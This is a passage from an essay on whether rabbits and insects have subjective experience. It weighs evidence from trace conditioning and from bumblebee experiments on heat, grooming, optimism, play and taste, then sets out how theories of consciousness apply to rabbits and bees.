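(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.82

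So you should go from 60% to 82%, and a more sceptical friend who began at 20% should go to 43%. You both used the evidence in the same way, but you still disagree because you started with different probabilities.

Now suppose you conclude from the guinea pigs that 80% of species without experiences would pass. Your estimate should then rise only from 60% to 63%, and your friend's from 20% to 22%. The size of the rise depends on how much more often species with experiences pass than species without them, and nobody knows how often species without them pass.

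A doctor can measure how often a new flu test gives a false positive by trying it on people who, according to another test, do not have flu. To do the same with trace conditioning, we would need animals that we already knew had no experiences. We could only identify them with another marker, which would need its own calibration. Human volunteers are a partial substitute, since they can tell us which stimuli they did not see. But their results only show what a brain that has experiences can do without using them, and an animal that never had any might have evolved different abilities.

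Using several markers of experience helps less than it may seem to, because the markers may not be independent. Suppose trace conditioning, reversal learning and cross-modal learning are each three times as common in species with experiences as in species without. If they were independent, a rabbit that passed all three would raise your sceptical friend's confidence that it has experiences from 20% to 87%. If all three depend on a single capacity for flexible learning, they are closer to one piece of evidence, and the friend's confidence should rise only to about 43%. If Birch's test found that the abilities vanish together under masking, that would show they are connected, and we should not count them as three separate pieces of evidence.

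The human results probably apply fairly well to rabbits, because the two brains have so much in common. For example, damage to the hippocampus disrupts trace learning in both species.

### The declarations and the doubters

The Cambridge Declaration of 2012 relied on that similarity when it appealed to the brain structures that generate consciousness. But identifying those structures is difficult. Shiller (2022), in *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?*, reviews experiments on rats without a cortex, which still do many things that look conscious. Shiller infers that either rats do not use conscious experience to guide their behaviour as we do, or their consciousness depends on different mechanisms from ours. He thinks this counts against the idea that mammals in general are conscious and other vertebrates are not.

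The New York Declaration of 2024, which Birch helped to organise, does not specify what mechanism produces experience. It claims strong support for experience in mammals and birds, and says that where experience is a realistic possibility, it would be irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal. The examples published alongside it come mostly from other animals, such as crows and octopuses, so evidence about rabbits has to come from elsewhere.

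Lau doubts that the support is so strong, and his own experiments suggest one reason, since few animal studies separate experience from strong processing as carefully as he and Passingham did in people. Joseph LeDoux regards verbal report as the gold standard and warns against relying on "nonverbal behavioral guesstimates". But reports have problems too, as the argument over who was aware in the eyeblink experiments shows, and a standard that only talking creatures can meet cannot show whether rabbits have experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sceptics of this kind typically doubt the quality of the evidence, and some worry that researchers who are too quick to say that rats have an anxiety like ours may expect too much of drugs that calm the rats. These sceptics do not usually claim that animals feel nothing.

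Marian Stamp Dawkins, who studies animal welfare, wrote in 2012 that "the explanatory gap is as wide as ever". A marker could indicate experience without closing that gap, just as people could recognise a fever before they knew what caused it. Her point has more force against the view that a good enough marker would settle whether an animal has experience. Dawkins also argues that protecting animals need not wait for an answer, because researchers can find out whether animals are healthy and have what they want without first showing that they are conscious.

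## What have experiments on insects found?

Researchers have less to go on when they ask whether a bee feels anything than when they ask about a rabbit. A bee has no cortex or hippocampus, so results from human volunteers do not carry over to it easily, and its hard face cannot grimace. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) takes its approach from the Swiss psychiatrist Auguste Forel and his contemporaries, who accepted around 1902 that nobody could prove what goes on in an ant's mind. They looked for likely signs of experience that together would make it more probable. Forel reported that ants that had lost a battle became easier to defeat again, neglected their work and ate their own brood.

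Those ants may have felt dejected, or losing may simply have made them behave more cautiously. The results of modern experiments can be interpreted in the same two ways, and experimenters usually start by trying to rule out a fixed reflex.

### Heat and sugar

A bee that avoided heat by a fixed reflex would avoid it just as strongly whatever food was on offer. *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this with 41 bumblebees. Each bee foraged alone among four feeders. Two always held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. Pink and yellow markings distinguished the two pairs. Each bee first made several trips with all the feeders at room temperature. The researchers then heated the two feeders that always held 40% solution to 55°C.

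When all four feeders held equally strong sugar, the bees made half of their visits to the first pair while it was cool and 30% once it was hot. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more the bees fed at the hot ones. They also landed on feeders without feeding about 2.5 times on their first trip but only 1.1 times on their last, which suggests that they had learned the colours and no longer had to try each feeder. The bees were therefore weighing remembered heat against remembered sugar, which requires a brain.

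This result is good evidence that the behavior is not a fixed reflex. It is weaker evidence of pain, because even a worm with about 300 neurons can choose between conflicting stimuli, and few people think the worm must suffer to do it. Gibbons and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with a capacity for pain.

### Tending a burn

Bumblebees groom an antenna that has been touched with a hot iron, much as people rub a bumped toe and rats rub their faces after an injection of an irritant. Some entomologists used to say that insects do nothing like this, but nobody had measured it before *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues, 2024). In that study of 82 bees, the researchers touched one antenna of 30 bees with a soldering iron at 65°C and one antenna of 28 others with an unheated iron, and left the rest untouched. In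 the next two minutes, bees in the hot group groomed the touched antenna for 6.7 seconds on average and the other antenna for 0.8 seconds. Bees in the unheated group groomed the touched antenna for 1.2 seconds and the other for 0.6 seconds, a difference that was not significant.

Over the full 25 minutes of filming, the bees groomed the touched antenna for much longer than the other one, whether or not the iron had been hot. Heat therefore increased grooming only at the start. The team, which had chosen a temperature that does bees no lasting harm, suggests that the nociceptive signal had faded after about two minutes.

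The grooming could still be a well-aimed reflex. In old experiments, frogs and dogs with severed spines moved their legs towards an irritated spot. Gibbons and colleagues answer that those movements were only roughly aimed, and that signals from a bee's antenna go straight to its brain. But a rabbit's blink at a puff of air also goes through its brain, and rabbits without a cortex can learn to time that blink. So a response that needs the brain does not show that the animal feels anything.

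### Eight criteria for pain

The antenna experiment also changed the bee's score on a widely used scale. Birch and colleagues drew up the scale in 2021 for a British government review of animals such as octopuses and crabs. It has eight criteria:

1. The animal has nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect harmful stimuli.
2. Its brain has regions that integrate information from different sources.
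3. Its nociceptors connect to those regions.
4. Anaesthetics or painkillers change its responses to harm.
5. It trades off avoiding harm against other goals.
6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending an injured part.
7. It learns from harm, beyond simply getting used to it or becoming more sensitive.
8. It values painkillers when it is injured.

Adult bees, wasps and ants (Hymenoptera) already met the first, second, fifth and seventh criteria. The grooming result added the sixth, and meeting five criteria counts as "strong evidence" on this scale. Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022) had earlier applied the scale to six orders of insects in *Can insects feel pain?*. That review drew on more than 300 studies, according to *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023). Flies and cockroaches met more of the criteria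 than bees did. According to *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, adults of both groups meet six with high or very high confidence.

The fly probably leads partly because far more laboratories study the nerves of fruit flies than those of bees, and an animal can only meet a criterion that somebody has tested. Adding up the criteria also hides differences in their weight. Any animal that pulls away from heat needs something like a nociceptor, whether or not it feels the heat, so meeting the first criterion is weak evidence of feeling on its own. Seeking out a painkiller only when injured would be much stronger evidence.

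The label "strong evidence" therefore does not mean a high probability of pain. The scale is a tool for deciding when lawmakers should take precautions, and a rough count of criteria may be enough for that. The count is harder to use for estimating how likely it is that a bee feels a burn because, as with rabbits, nobody knows how many criteria an animal without experience would meet.

### A surprise drop of sugar

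Sentience includes pleasant feelings as well as pain, and some of the best-known work on bees is about something like good mood. Anxious or unhappy people tend to expect the worst from ambiguous signs, and psychologists have adapted this tendency into a test for animals. In 2016 a team in Lars Chittka's laboratory at Queen Mary University of London trained 24 bumblebees to find sugar water in a cylinder under a card of one colour, such as blue, and plain water in a cylinder under a green card on the other side of the arena. The team then showed them cards of intermediate colours in intermediate positions. Just before this test, half of the bees received an unexpected drop of strong sugar solution, less than a twentieth of what a bee's stomach can hold. These bees entered the cylinder under the middle card sooner than the others, as though they expected sugar there.

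The team also tested whether sugar simply made the bees more eager to explore anything new, or more active. The sugar made no difference when the new cards did not lie between the two familiar ones, and although it warmed the bees' bodies, they flew no faster. In another test, a padded trap held each bee for three seconds, as a crab spider might, and bees that had just had sugar went back to foraging sooner. Sugar no longer affected either this recovery or the bees' response to the in-between cards when the team gave them fluphenazine, which blocks dopamine, one of the brain's chemical signals. The drug was not simply slowing the bees down, because bees given it without sugar returned to foraging about as quickly as untreated bees without sugar.

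Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa (2017), in *Do Insects Have Emotions?*, thought the drop had instead increased the bees' appetite, making them readier to accept a doubtful flower. Bees can fly at four or five metres a second, so the 61-centimetre arena was too short to reveal small differences in speed. The three researchers also found the dopamine result puzzling, because earlier work on bees pointed to octopamine as the signal for sugar rewards. The drug the team had used to block octopamine mainly affects serotonin.

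*Shared feelings?* (Mendl, 2026) describes a later experiment that answered part of this. It used a T-shaped maze whose colour indicated which way to turn. For some bees, a blue maze meant strong sugar in the right arm and a green one meant weaker sugar in the left. When the maze was an ambiguous colour, bees that had just had a surprise drop were more likely than controls to turn towards the arm associated with strong sugar (48 bees in each group). The experiment measured which way the bees turned, not how fast they moved, so general excitement cannot explain the result. A stronger appetite might, if it draws bees towards the richer option.

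Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is itself a mental state, so this explanation only replaces one emotion-like state with another. That seems too quick, because a drive that pushes an animal towards food need not feel like anything, even though hunger usually does to a person. Mendl explains that pessimism after bad experiences could make evolutionary sense, because where things have recently gone badly they are likely to go badly again, so animals benefit from being cautious in doubtful cases. The same reasoning would favour optimism after a reward. This only requires the animal's brain to update its expectations, whether or not the bee also feels cheerful.

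In the same group of experiments, a bee that spent 30 seconds with another bee that had just drunk sugar became as optimistic as if she had drunk it herself. This did not happen in the dark, and it happened through a transparent partition only if the partition was long. The researchers think the long partition kept the bees closer together, and Mendl points out that they could check this by measuring how long the bees spent near each other. He describes an affective state as having behavioural, bodily, cognitive and conscious components, and says researchers can measure the first three in bees but have to infer the last.

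### Rolling balls

In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) placed small balls near a bumblebee nest and did not reward the bees for moving them. Individual bees rolled balls between 1 and 117 times, according to Queen Mary University of London's *First ever study shows bumble bees play*. Another 42 bees had access to two chambers of different colours, only one of which contained balls. When the team later emptied both chambers and let the bees choose, they preferred the colour of the chamber that had held the balls.

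Foraging seems an unlikely explanation for the rolling, because bees give up on an empty flower after a few visits but came back to the balls repeatedly. The second experiment is more informative, because the preference for an empty chamber suggests that rolling had been rewarding in itself. Younger bees also rolled more than older ones, which matches the pattern of play in vertebrates.

It is harder to say why rolling balls is rewarding for bees, in the sense that they repeat it and return to places where they did it. Play often trains movements that an animal needs later, and young bees have to learn to handle complicated flowers, so evolution might have made rolling round objects rewarding for that reason. People usually find such activities fun, but whether bees do is still an open question.

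### Sweet and bitter

In July 2026 Yonghe Zhou and colleagues reported a way to test whether bees like something as well as whether they want it. Newborn babies and baby rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Bumblebees do something similar with the glossa, the long tongue they use to drink nectar. Andrew Barron, one of the team, writes in *Bees ‘facial expressions’ may be a sign of their inner lives* (2026) that a bee keeps extending and retracting her tongue in empty air after she has finished a drop of sugar water. After salty water she backs away, shakes her head and wipes her tongue. The team filmed bees from 18 colonies, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Seem to ‘Lick Their Lips’ After Sweet Treats*, and also tested plain and bitter water.

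The movements could be simple reflexes, each triggered by a particular taste, as a tap below the knee makes the leg kick. To test this, the team briefly warmed some bees to 40°C, which dehydrated them. These bees drank the salty water and then made the tongue movements that normally follow sugar. So the movements depend on what the bee needs as well as what she tastes.

The team then tried to separate liking from wanting. Asian Scientist's *Bumblebees Make ‘Yum’ And ‘Eww’ Faces, Study Finds* (2026) describes how they made the sugar less attractive by mixing in salt, giving it to bees that were nearly full, or offering a weak solution straight after a rich one. The bees nearly always drank but rarely made the tongue movements afterwards. Dopamine and octopamine made bees keener to feed without increasing the movements. Anandamide, a chemical related to the active ingredient of cannabis, increased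 the movements without making bees keener to feed. In mammals, too, dopamine mainly drives wanting, while chemicals like anandamide enhance liking.

These are careful experiments, and the last one is hard to explain if bees have only a single scale from "approach" to "avoid". But a response can depend on the state of the body and still be unfelt. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren found that rats still licked and gaped at the right tastes after surgery had disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem. If those rats felt nothing, the mammalian version of the marker can also occur without feeling.

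Barron calls the bees' responses "subjective", but he claims only to have measured their inner physiological state, and he says the study does not show conclusively that bees feel liking or disliking. The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs similarly told the Chinese journalist 王 (2026), in *蜜蜂拥有内心世界* ("Bees have an inner world"), that an expression is not the same thing as an emotion, because actors can put on expressions and people with paralysed faces still have emotions. He thought the study showed that bees value tastes flexibly, but not that they feel pleasure in the human sense.

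### Learning across a gap

Trace conditioning, in which a gap separates a signal from what it predicts, was one of the more promising markers in rabbits, and insects can do it too. Fruit flies learn in one trial to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock, and they still remember it a day later. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* notes that they can also learn when a gap separates the smell from the shock.

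In 2022 Dhruv Grover and colleagues compared delay and trace conditioning in flies that steered through a virtual scene. During trace conditioning, when a fly had to learn across a gap, certain brain cells stayed active after the picture disappeared. Distracting the fly disturbed this activity. Distraction also prevented trace conditioning in Clark and Squire's volunteers, but it left delay conditioning intact.

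Honeybees can learn to extend their tongues in response to a smell that ends several seconds before the sugar arrives. Paul Szyszka and colleagues reported in 2011 that the bees learned less well as the gap grew, and that practice with gaps let them learn across longer ones.

Guinea pigs could learn across a gap without a working forebrain, so the flies' ability to do so is only weak evidence that insects feel anything. The experiments do show that a fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, can retain a signal after it ends, and that something else can interrupt this retention.

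### Headless cockroaches

After repeated shocks they cannot escape, many animals do not try to avoid later shocks, even when they could. Psychologists call this learned helplessness, and in people it looks like despair. Chittka and colleagues point out that experimenters have produced it in rats with severed spinal cords and in cockroaches without heads.

In 1962 the zoologist Adrian Horridge developed a way to test learning in headless cockroaches. One headless cockroach hangs above a dish of salt water and receives a shock whenever one of its legs drops low enough to touch the water. It soon keeps the leg raised. A second headless cockroach receives a shock each time the first one does, wherever its own leg is. When the second cockroach can later avoid shocks by raising its leg, it does worse than the first did. Evidently the clusters of nerve cells in the thorax that control the legs can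 learn without the brain, and can even learn not to try to avoid shocks.

Chittka and colleagues conclude from this that an animal can look miserable without being sentient. They add that antidepressants probably would not help an animal whose brain is disconnected, although they do help some intact insects. Crickets that repeatedly lose fights, for example, withstand the stress better when given drugs that act on serotonin. In *Establishment and Validation of a CUMS Model for Depression-like Behavior in Honeybees*, honeybees exposed to a series of mild, unpredictable stresses moved less and lost some of their preference for sugar. Fluoxetine (Prozac) partly restored their activity and brought back the preference. But the claim about animals with disconnected brains is a prediction, and even if it is right, it shows only that the drugs act on the brain. Serotonin affects how insects feed,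 move and fight, so a drug that changes serotonin can change all of these behaviors without improving the insect's mood.

Researchers can also use headless insects to find out which reactions need a head. For up to three weeks after losing a leg, fruit flies try to escape from a surface at 38°C, which would not normally bother them. Flies without heads cannot complete the escape, even with the nerve cord intact. But the increased sensitivity to warmth comes from the death of inhibitory cells in the nerve cord, which would otherwise weaken the signal.

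### Walking on a crushed foot

In a 1984 paper, Craig Eisemann and colleagues described insects that put their full weight on a crushed foot, and a locust that kept eating while a mantis ate it. A mammal in the same state would limp or stop feeding. The paper has been cited hundreds of times and has become the main evidence against insect pain, according to Rowe's *The Era Beyond Eisemann et al. (1984)*, a summary of a reply by the biologist Meghan Barrett and the philosopher Bob Fischer.

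Faunalytics' *It's Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don't Feel Pain* lists two corrections to the biology in the 1984 paper. That paper said that insects have no nociceptors, but they do, which strengthens the case that they feel pain. It also said that they have opioid receptors, which are part of the pain system in vertebrates, but later research found that they do not, which weakens the case.

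The observations were anecdotes, and the few measurements since then do not fit them well. Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, anaesthetised black garden ants and either burned one foot, cut it off or only handled it. Twenty minutes later 43% of the burned ants were limping, against 3% of the controls. Four days later the team put ants on a slowly heating plate. Control ants began to speed up at 38°C, which ants avoid if they can, and ants that had lost a foot did so at 36°C. Burned ants did not speed up until 40°C, the opposite of what the team had predicted. By a second measure, the share of time spent moving, both injured groups reacted at a lower temperature than the controls.

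The ants changed how they walked after an injury, and for days afterwards some of them reacted to milder heat. The heat sensitivity is weaker evidence of pain than it may seem, because nerve cells that have become easier to excite would produce it on their own. The limp could also be a mechanical effect of the injury. Still, these changes show that insects do not always carry on as if nothing had happened.

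The locust is still a difficulty. It could be in pain and eating anyway, as soldiers sometimes notice a wound only after the fighting is over, but soldiers do eventually notice. It seems more likely that some insects do not feel some kinds of damage. An insect can leave a hot surface but can rarely do anything about losing part of its body, so evolution may have given insects strong reactions to heat and almost none to being eaten. If insects feel pain, they may feel it from fewer kinds of injury than we do.

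### What a robot could do

The biologist Shelley Adamo has argued in several papers that such behaviour is poor evidence of pain. Engineers can build robots that learn to avoid damage and weigh it against other goals. A cleaning robot that stops work to recharge trades one need against another, and nobody thinks it feels its battery running low. Adamo also argues that natural selection favours insect brains that are small and use little energy. If a simple mechanism produces the right behaviour, there would be no advantage in evolving pain as well.

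If we are right that the robots feel nothing, the comparison with them shows that none of the behaviours requires feeling, but it shows less about what probably causes the behaviours in bees. A robot built to limp does so because its builder wanted it to. Bees evolved with neurons, dopamine and a distant ancestor in common with us, and nobody designed them to look as though they were in pain. The argument about the resources pain would require depends on what pain is. A small brain might well do without pain if it is an extra process on top of weighing and remembering harms, but if pain just is a way of weighing harms, a brain that already weighs them needs no extra resources for it.

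In 2021, Brian Key and colleagues argued that a brain can feel a stimulus only if it also models its own processing of that stimulus, and that the fruit fly's brain lacks the connections for this. Anyone who accepts this theory has a reason to deny that flies feel pain, however they behave in experiments, but a skeptic will want to know why a brain must model itself to feel pain.

Marian Stamp Dawkins's doubt that we can close the explanatory gap applies to bees as much as to rabbits. On her view, showing that bees meet a sixth or seventh criterion would not close it.

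### Insects and mice

Chittka and colleagues argue that insects are held to a stricter standard than rodents. When a rat learns that a tone predicts a shock, it freezes at the tone, and its heartbeat and breathing change. Researchers call this fear conditioning. Flies and bees learn the same kind of link, and experimenters have found similar changes in behaviour, breathing and heart rate in insects, but researchers commonly call it "just" classical conditioning. Chittka and colleagues also do not think that a brain more like ours guarantees a mind more like ours. Chimpanzees, for example, have the brain areas that people use for speech, but they do not talk.

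The words used for mice and bees differ more than the results do. A result that would count as evidence of fear in a mouse should count for something in a bee. But we need not be equally confident about both animals, because the mouse shares with us a cortex, a hippocampus and a much more recent ancestor, so the bee experiments start from a lower probability. The chimpanzee shows that a shared structure can lack a shared function, but shared structure is still evidence. Researchers could also treat the two animals equally by not using the word "fear" for either. LeDoux, who studied conditioning in rats for decades, thinks they should not have used it for rats.

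The case for subjective experience in insects is also stronger now than it was when Forel watched his ants. Bees use memory to weigh heat against sugar, change their reaction to salt when they are dehydrated, and respond differently to an ambiguous flower after an unexpected reward. These flexible valuations depend on the brain, and a thermostat or a headless cockroach does much less. They show that bees do not act only by fixed reflexes.

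Yet even people seem able to value something more without feeling any different. In 2005 Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger flashed happy or angry faces at volunteers too briefly for them to notice, then offered them a drink. Thirsty volunteers poured and drank more after the happy faces, but reported no change in mood. They may have had a faint feeling that they did not report. If they had no such feeling, their brains assigned the drink a higher value, which depended on their thirst, without their feeling it.

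Bees cannot say how they feel, as the volunteers could, and Birch's masking test is the nearest substitute. If a masked stimulus still made a bee turn away but no longer affected its trade-offs or memory, bees would show the same split between conscious and unconscious perception that people show. That would be better evidence than meeting another criterion on the scale, although a sceptic could still ask whether the bee consciously saw the unmasked stimulus.

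## What do materialist theories of consciousness say about rabbits and bees?

If materialists knew which physical process experience is, they could look for it inside a bee instead of guessing from the bee's behavior. Several theories propose such a process, but nearly all of them start from people, who can report what they experience, and must then be extended to animals that cannot. Theorists seldom discuss rabbits, so we usually have to work out from a theory's requirements whether it implies that rabbits have experiences.

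### Broadcasting

The brain does most of its work without our noticing. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once, making it available for speech, memory, planning and decisions. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed it. In people, this broadcasting seems to depend on the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The evidence comes from brain recordings of volunteers shown pictures that they see on some trials and miss on others.

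A materialist who accepts the theory can say that a rabbit feels a burn if information about the burn reaches enough of the rabbit's other systems, but it is hard to say what counts as enough. In the paper that set out his facilitation hypothesis, Birch points out that the human evidence concerns adults who can talk. A rabbit's brain has no speech system to broadcast to, and presumably none for working out what others think. If any broadcasting at all were enough, very simple robots would be conscious, and if every human system were necessary, only people would be. Birch thinks that to set the requirement between these extremes, we would first have to know which animals and which brain-damaged patients are conscious.

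Rabbits meet most materialist criteria for consciousness, since they use what they hear and feel to learn, remember and choose. Whether bees qualify depends on the version of global workspace theory, as Overgaard (2021) explains in *Insect Consciousness*. Bees may have a workspace if it can be any system that shares information widely, because insects seem to have attention and working memory, but they do not have one if it must be a prefrontal network.

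### Cortex or midbrain

Some researchers tie experience to the cortex itself. People who deny that fish feel pain argue that feeling pain requires a neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, which fish lack. The philosopher Matthias Michel, in *Fish and Microchips*, calls this the "no cortex, no cry" argument, and it applies equally to bees, which also lack a neocortex. There is good evidence from people that the cortex is involved in pain. For example, activity in the insular cortex rises and falls with how much a pain hurts. A rabbit has a neocortex, so the argument gives no reason to doubt that a burn hurts it. But it implies that the rabbits that learned to blink after losing their neocortex felt no pain.

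The neuroscientist Björn Merker thinks that the midbrain, a much older structure underneath the cortex, can support experience without it. When an image slides across a rabbit's eye, either something has moved or the rabbit has, and its brain has to work out which. According to Merker, the midbrain solves this problem for all the senses together by building a single model of the animal in its surroundings, weighted by what the body needs. The model gives the animal a point of view, and Merker holds that this makes experience possible. His main evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are missing most of their cortex from birth. Some of them turned towards things, seemed to recognise people and responded to their siblings with apparent emotion. If Merker is right, a rabbit could feel a burn even without its neocortex.

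Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, extended this view to insects. They argue that the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain, does a similar job. It combines what the insect sees, including the polarisation of sunlight, with signals from the body to track where the insect is and how it is moving. Other parts of the brain add memories and signals about hunger, sleep and reward.

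Merker himself excluded insects because he thought that each part of an insect's body chose its own movements. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, reply that a small injury near the central complex can leave an insect unable to act of its own accord. They do not attribute experience to box jellyfish, which hunt with well-developed eyes but have no central control, or to nematode worms, which have central control but cannot tell where things are and so search at random when hungry. A hungry bee, by contrast, flies back to where it found food before.

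The human evidence is the theory's weak point. Birch notes that children with hydranencephaly keep varying amounts of cortex, which might explain their behaviour. Michel adds that monkeys and people with damage to the visual cortex can follow a target with their eyes without consciously seeing it, so the children might also have tracked objects without consciously seeing them. This condition, blindsight, looks like a counterexample to the theory, because the patients have an intact midbrain and still report seeing nothing. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insect consciousness*, answer that the midbrain supplies the capacity for experience and the cortex much of its content, so damage to the visual cortex can remove sight and leave the capacity intact. This accounts for blindsight, but the theory still lacks the evidence it most needs, a report of feeling something from a person without a cortex.

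Birch calls the general problem the dilemma of demandingness. We have good evidence that a healthy human brain with a full workspace is enough for experience, because people with such brains can report their experiences, but no other animal has a brain like that. A theory with weaker requirements covers more animals, but its supporters have to rely more on evidence from patients who cannot report.

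Other critics asked why a bee could not have the model Barron and Klein describe and still feel nothing. *Insect thoughts* (Conscious Entities, 2016) points out that if the Mary and zombie thought experiments are sound, no anatomy could show that a creature has qualia. Klein and Barron call themselves type-C materialists, Chalmers's term for people who grant that we cannot yet see why a physical process should feel like anything but expect that we eventually will. On this view, science should show where the zombie argument goes wrong.

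### Representing the world and representing oneself

A driver lost in thought may stop at a red light and remember nothing about it. According to higher-order theories, she consciously experienced the light only if she also represented herself as seeing it. Similarly, a burn would hurt a rabbit only if the rabbit registered the burn and was also, in some way, aware of registering it. In *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds*, Allen-Hermanson (2008) thinks these theories plainly imply that there is nothing it is like to be a fish, a lizard or an insect. Critics have long complained that they also seem to rule out experience in human babies.

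Whether rabbits are conscious on this view depends on how sophisticated this self-representation must be. If it requires a concept of experience, rabbits are almost certainly not conscious. If simple monitoring of the brain's own signals is enough, rabbits may be conscious, but so may bees. Klein and Barron made this point against Brian Key, who denies that flies feel pain because their brains cannot model their own processing. Nerve cells in an insect's antennal and visual lobes summarise sensory signals, and feedback from the centre of the brain alters them. Key would presumably require more than that, and he needs to say how much more. Lau and LeDoux, who both defend higher-order theories, doubt that the evidence for consciousness is strong even in mammals.

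Michael Tye's theory requires less for experience. He is a representationalist, as Jackson later became, and he holds that a sensory representation is an experience if it is in a position to affect what the creature believes and wants. The body also tracks its blood sugar, but those signals do not feed into beliefs, so on his theory they are not felt.

In "The Problem of Simple Minds" (1997), Tye applied the theory to honey bees. He argued that a creature has simple beliefs, and therefore experiences, if it changes its behaviour in the light of what it senses. Bees meet this test because they learn smells, colours and landmarks, search for new hive sites and use one another's dances to find food, and rabbits meet it easily. Caterpillars don't, because each of their few behaviours is an automatic response to a stimulus.

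Tye also thought that a creature cannot suffer if it cannot think about its own experiences. He said that when something briefly distracts you from a headache, the headache continues but you do not suffer from it. On this view, a bee could be in pain without suffering, and so could a rabbit if it never thinks about its pain. Allen-Hermanson objects that it is hard to see how a headache can be painful when nobody is feeling it.

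### Natural zombies

Allen-Hermanson accepts much of Tye's theory but thinks it gives the opposite verdict on bees. They may be what he calls natural zombies, creatures that perceive, learn and act without experiencing anything. Unlike the zombies in Chalmers's argument, they would not be physical copies of conscious beings. Allen-Hermanson argues roughly as follows:

1. Either bees have beliefs or they do not.
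2. If they do not, Tye's theory implies that they have no experiences.
3. If they do, it is because they learn from their senses and act on what they learn. But blindsight patients and monkeys do that too, without visual experience, and bees seem to process information in a similar way.
4. So in either case bees probably have no experiences.

The third step is the controversial one. Tye can reply that a thirsty patient with blindsight will not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of his visual field, so the information is not ready to affect his beliefs and desires. Allen-Hermanson takes this seriously but points to Helen, a monkey without a primary visual cortex whom the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey studied for years. Without prompting, Helen walked around obstacles, picked currants off the floor and aimed ahead of a running cockroach when grabbing at it.

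Bees, like Helen, act without prompting. But Allen-Hermanson also says that information in blindsight generally stays cut off from the other senses and from practical reasoning, and later research has weakened the comparison with bees on this point. In 2020 Cwyn Solvi and colleagues found that bumblebees that had learned to tell balls from cubes by touch, in the dark, could then tell them apart by sight. The bumblebees that weighed remembered heat against sugar were also combining information in a way that is hard to match in blindsight.

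Allen-Hermanson proposed an experiment modelled on Cowey and Stoerig's work with monkeys. A bee first learns to land on whichever artificial flower has just lit up. It then has to indicate whether any flower lit up, by flying to a blue pad for "yes" or a yellow one for "no". He predicts that a naturally blindsighted bee would learn the first task and fail the second. But the monkeys had one healthy half of the visual field, where they used the "no light" response correctly, so the experimenters knew they understood it. The bee experiment would have no such comparison, so a failure might only mean that bees are bad at learning such rules.

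### Integrated information

According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness is the ability of a network to influence itself as a whole. The theory's measure of this, phi, is roughly how much of that influence would disappear if you divided the network at its weakest point. In a camera's sensor each cell responds to light independently, so dividing the sensor loses nothing and its phi is zero. Nobody can calculate phi for a whole brain, because there are far too many ways to divide it. But brain cells constantly affect one another, so phi is surely well above zero for a rabbit's brain and very probably for a bee's. Klein and Barron remark that conscious insects are far from the most striking prediction of such theories, which also allow experience in many other complex systems.

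Tononi and his colleagues do not regard integrated information theory as materialist. They start from experience, which they consider the only thing certain to exist, and define physical existence in terms of the power to cause and undergo change. A materialist could still use phi to judge which physical systems have experiences.

| Theory | What makes a state an experience | Rabbit | Bee |
|---|---|---|---|
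| Global workspace | The brain broadcasts it widely | Probably, if a smaller workspace than ours is enough | Possibly, but not if it takes a prefrontal cortex |
| Cortical theories | It occurs in a neocortex | Probably | No |
| Midbrain view | It belongs to a single model of the moving animal and its needs | Yes | Yes, according to Barron and Klein |
| Higher-order theories | The creature represents itself as being in it | Doubtful | Very probably not |
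| Tye's representationalism | It represents something and is ready to affect beliefs and desires | Yes | Yes for Tye, no for Allen-Hermanson |
| Integrated information (not materialist, according to its authors) | It belongs to a network with enough influence on itself as a whole | Yes | Very probably |

### Testing two theories against each other

Experiments on people might shorten this list. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025), describe a test that leading supporters of both theories helped design. The two sides agreed in advance on what would count as failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

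The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and one and a half seconds each. The researchers recorded brain activity in 120 of them with magnetic resonance imaging and in 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. The test had three parts:

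- **Where the brain holds what a person sees.** Integrated information theorists expected to find it mainly at the back of the cortex, and workspace theorists expected to find it in the prefrontal cortex as well. From the electrodes, a computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy at the back and about 70% at the front. But the prefrontal electrodes did not show which way a face was turned, although the participants could plainly see it.
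- **How long the activity lasts.** Integrated information theorists predicted activity at the back for as long as the picture was visible, and 25 of the 657 electrodes there showed it. Workspace theorists predicted a burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes matched that prediction.
- **Which areas work together.** Integrated information theorists predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. Workspace theorists predicted a short-lived link between the front and the areas that recognise faces and objects. It did not appear on the measure chosen in advance, but it did on another that the researchers tried afterwards.

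Both theories therefore failed on something their supporters had agreed was important, but Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence. There is no agreed way to balance a success in one part against a failure in another. Supporters can also change their minds about where in the brain the workspace or the integrated network is without giving up the central idea. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), workspace theorists have since published their own interpretation of the data.

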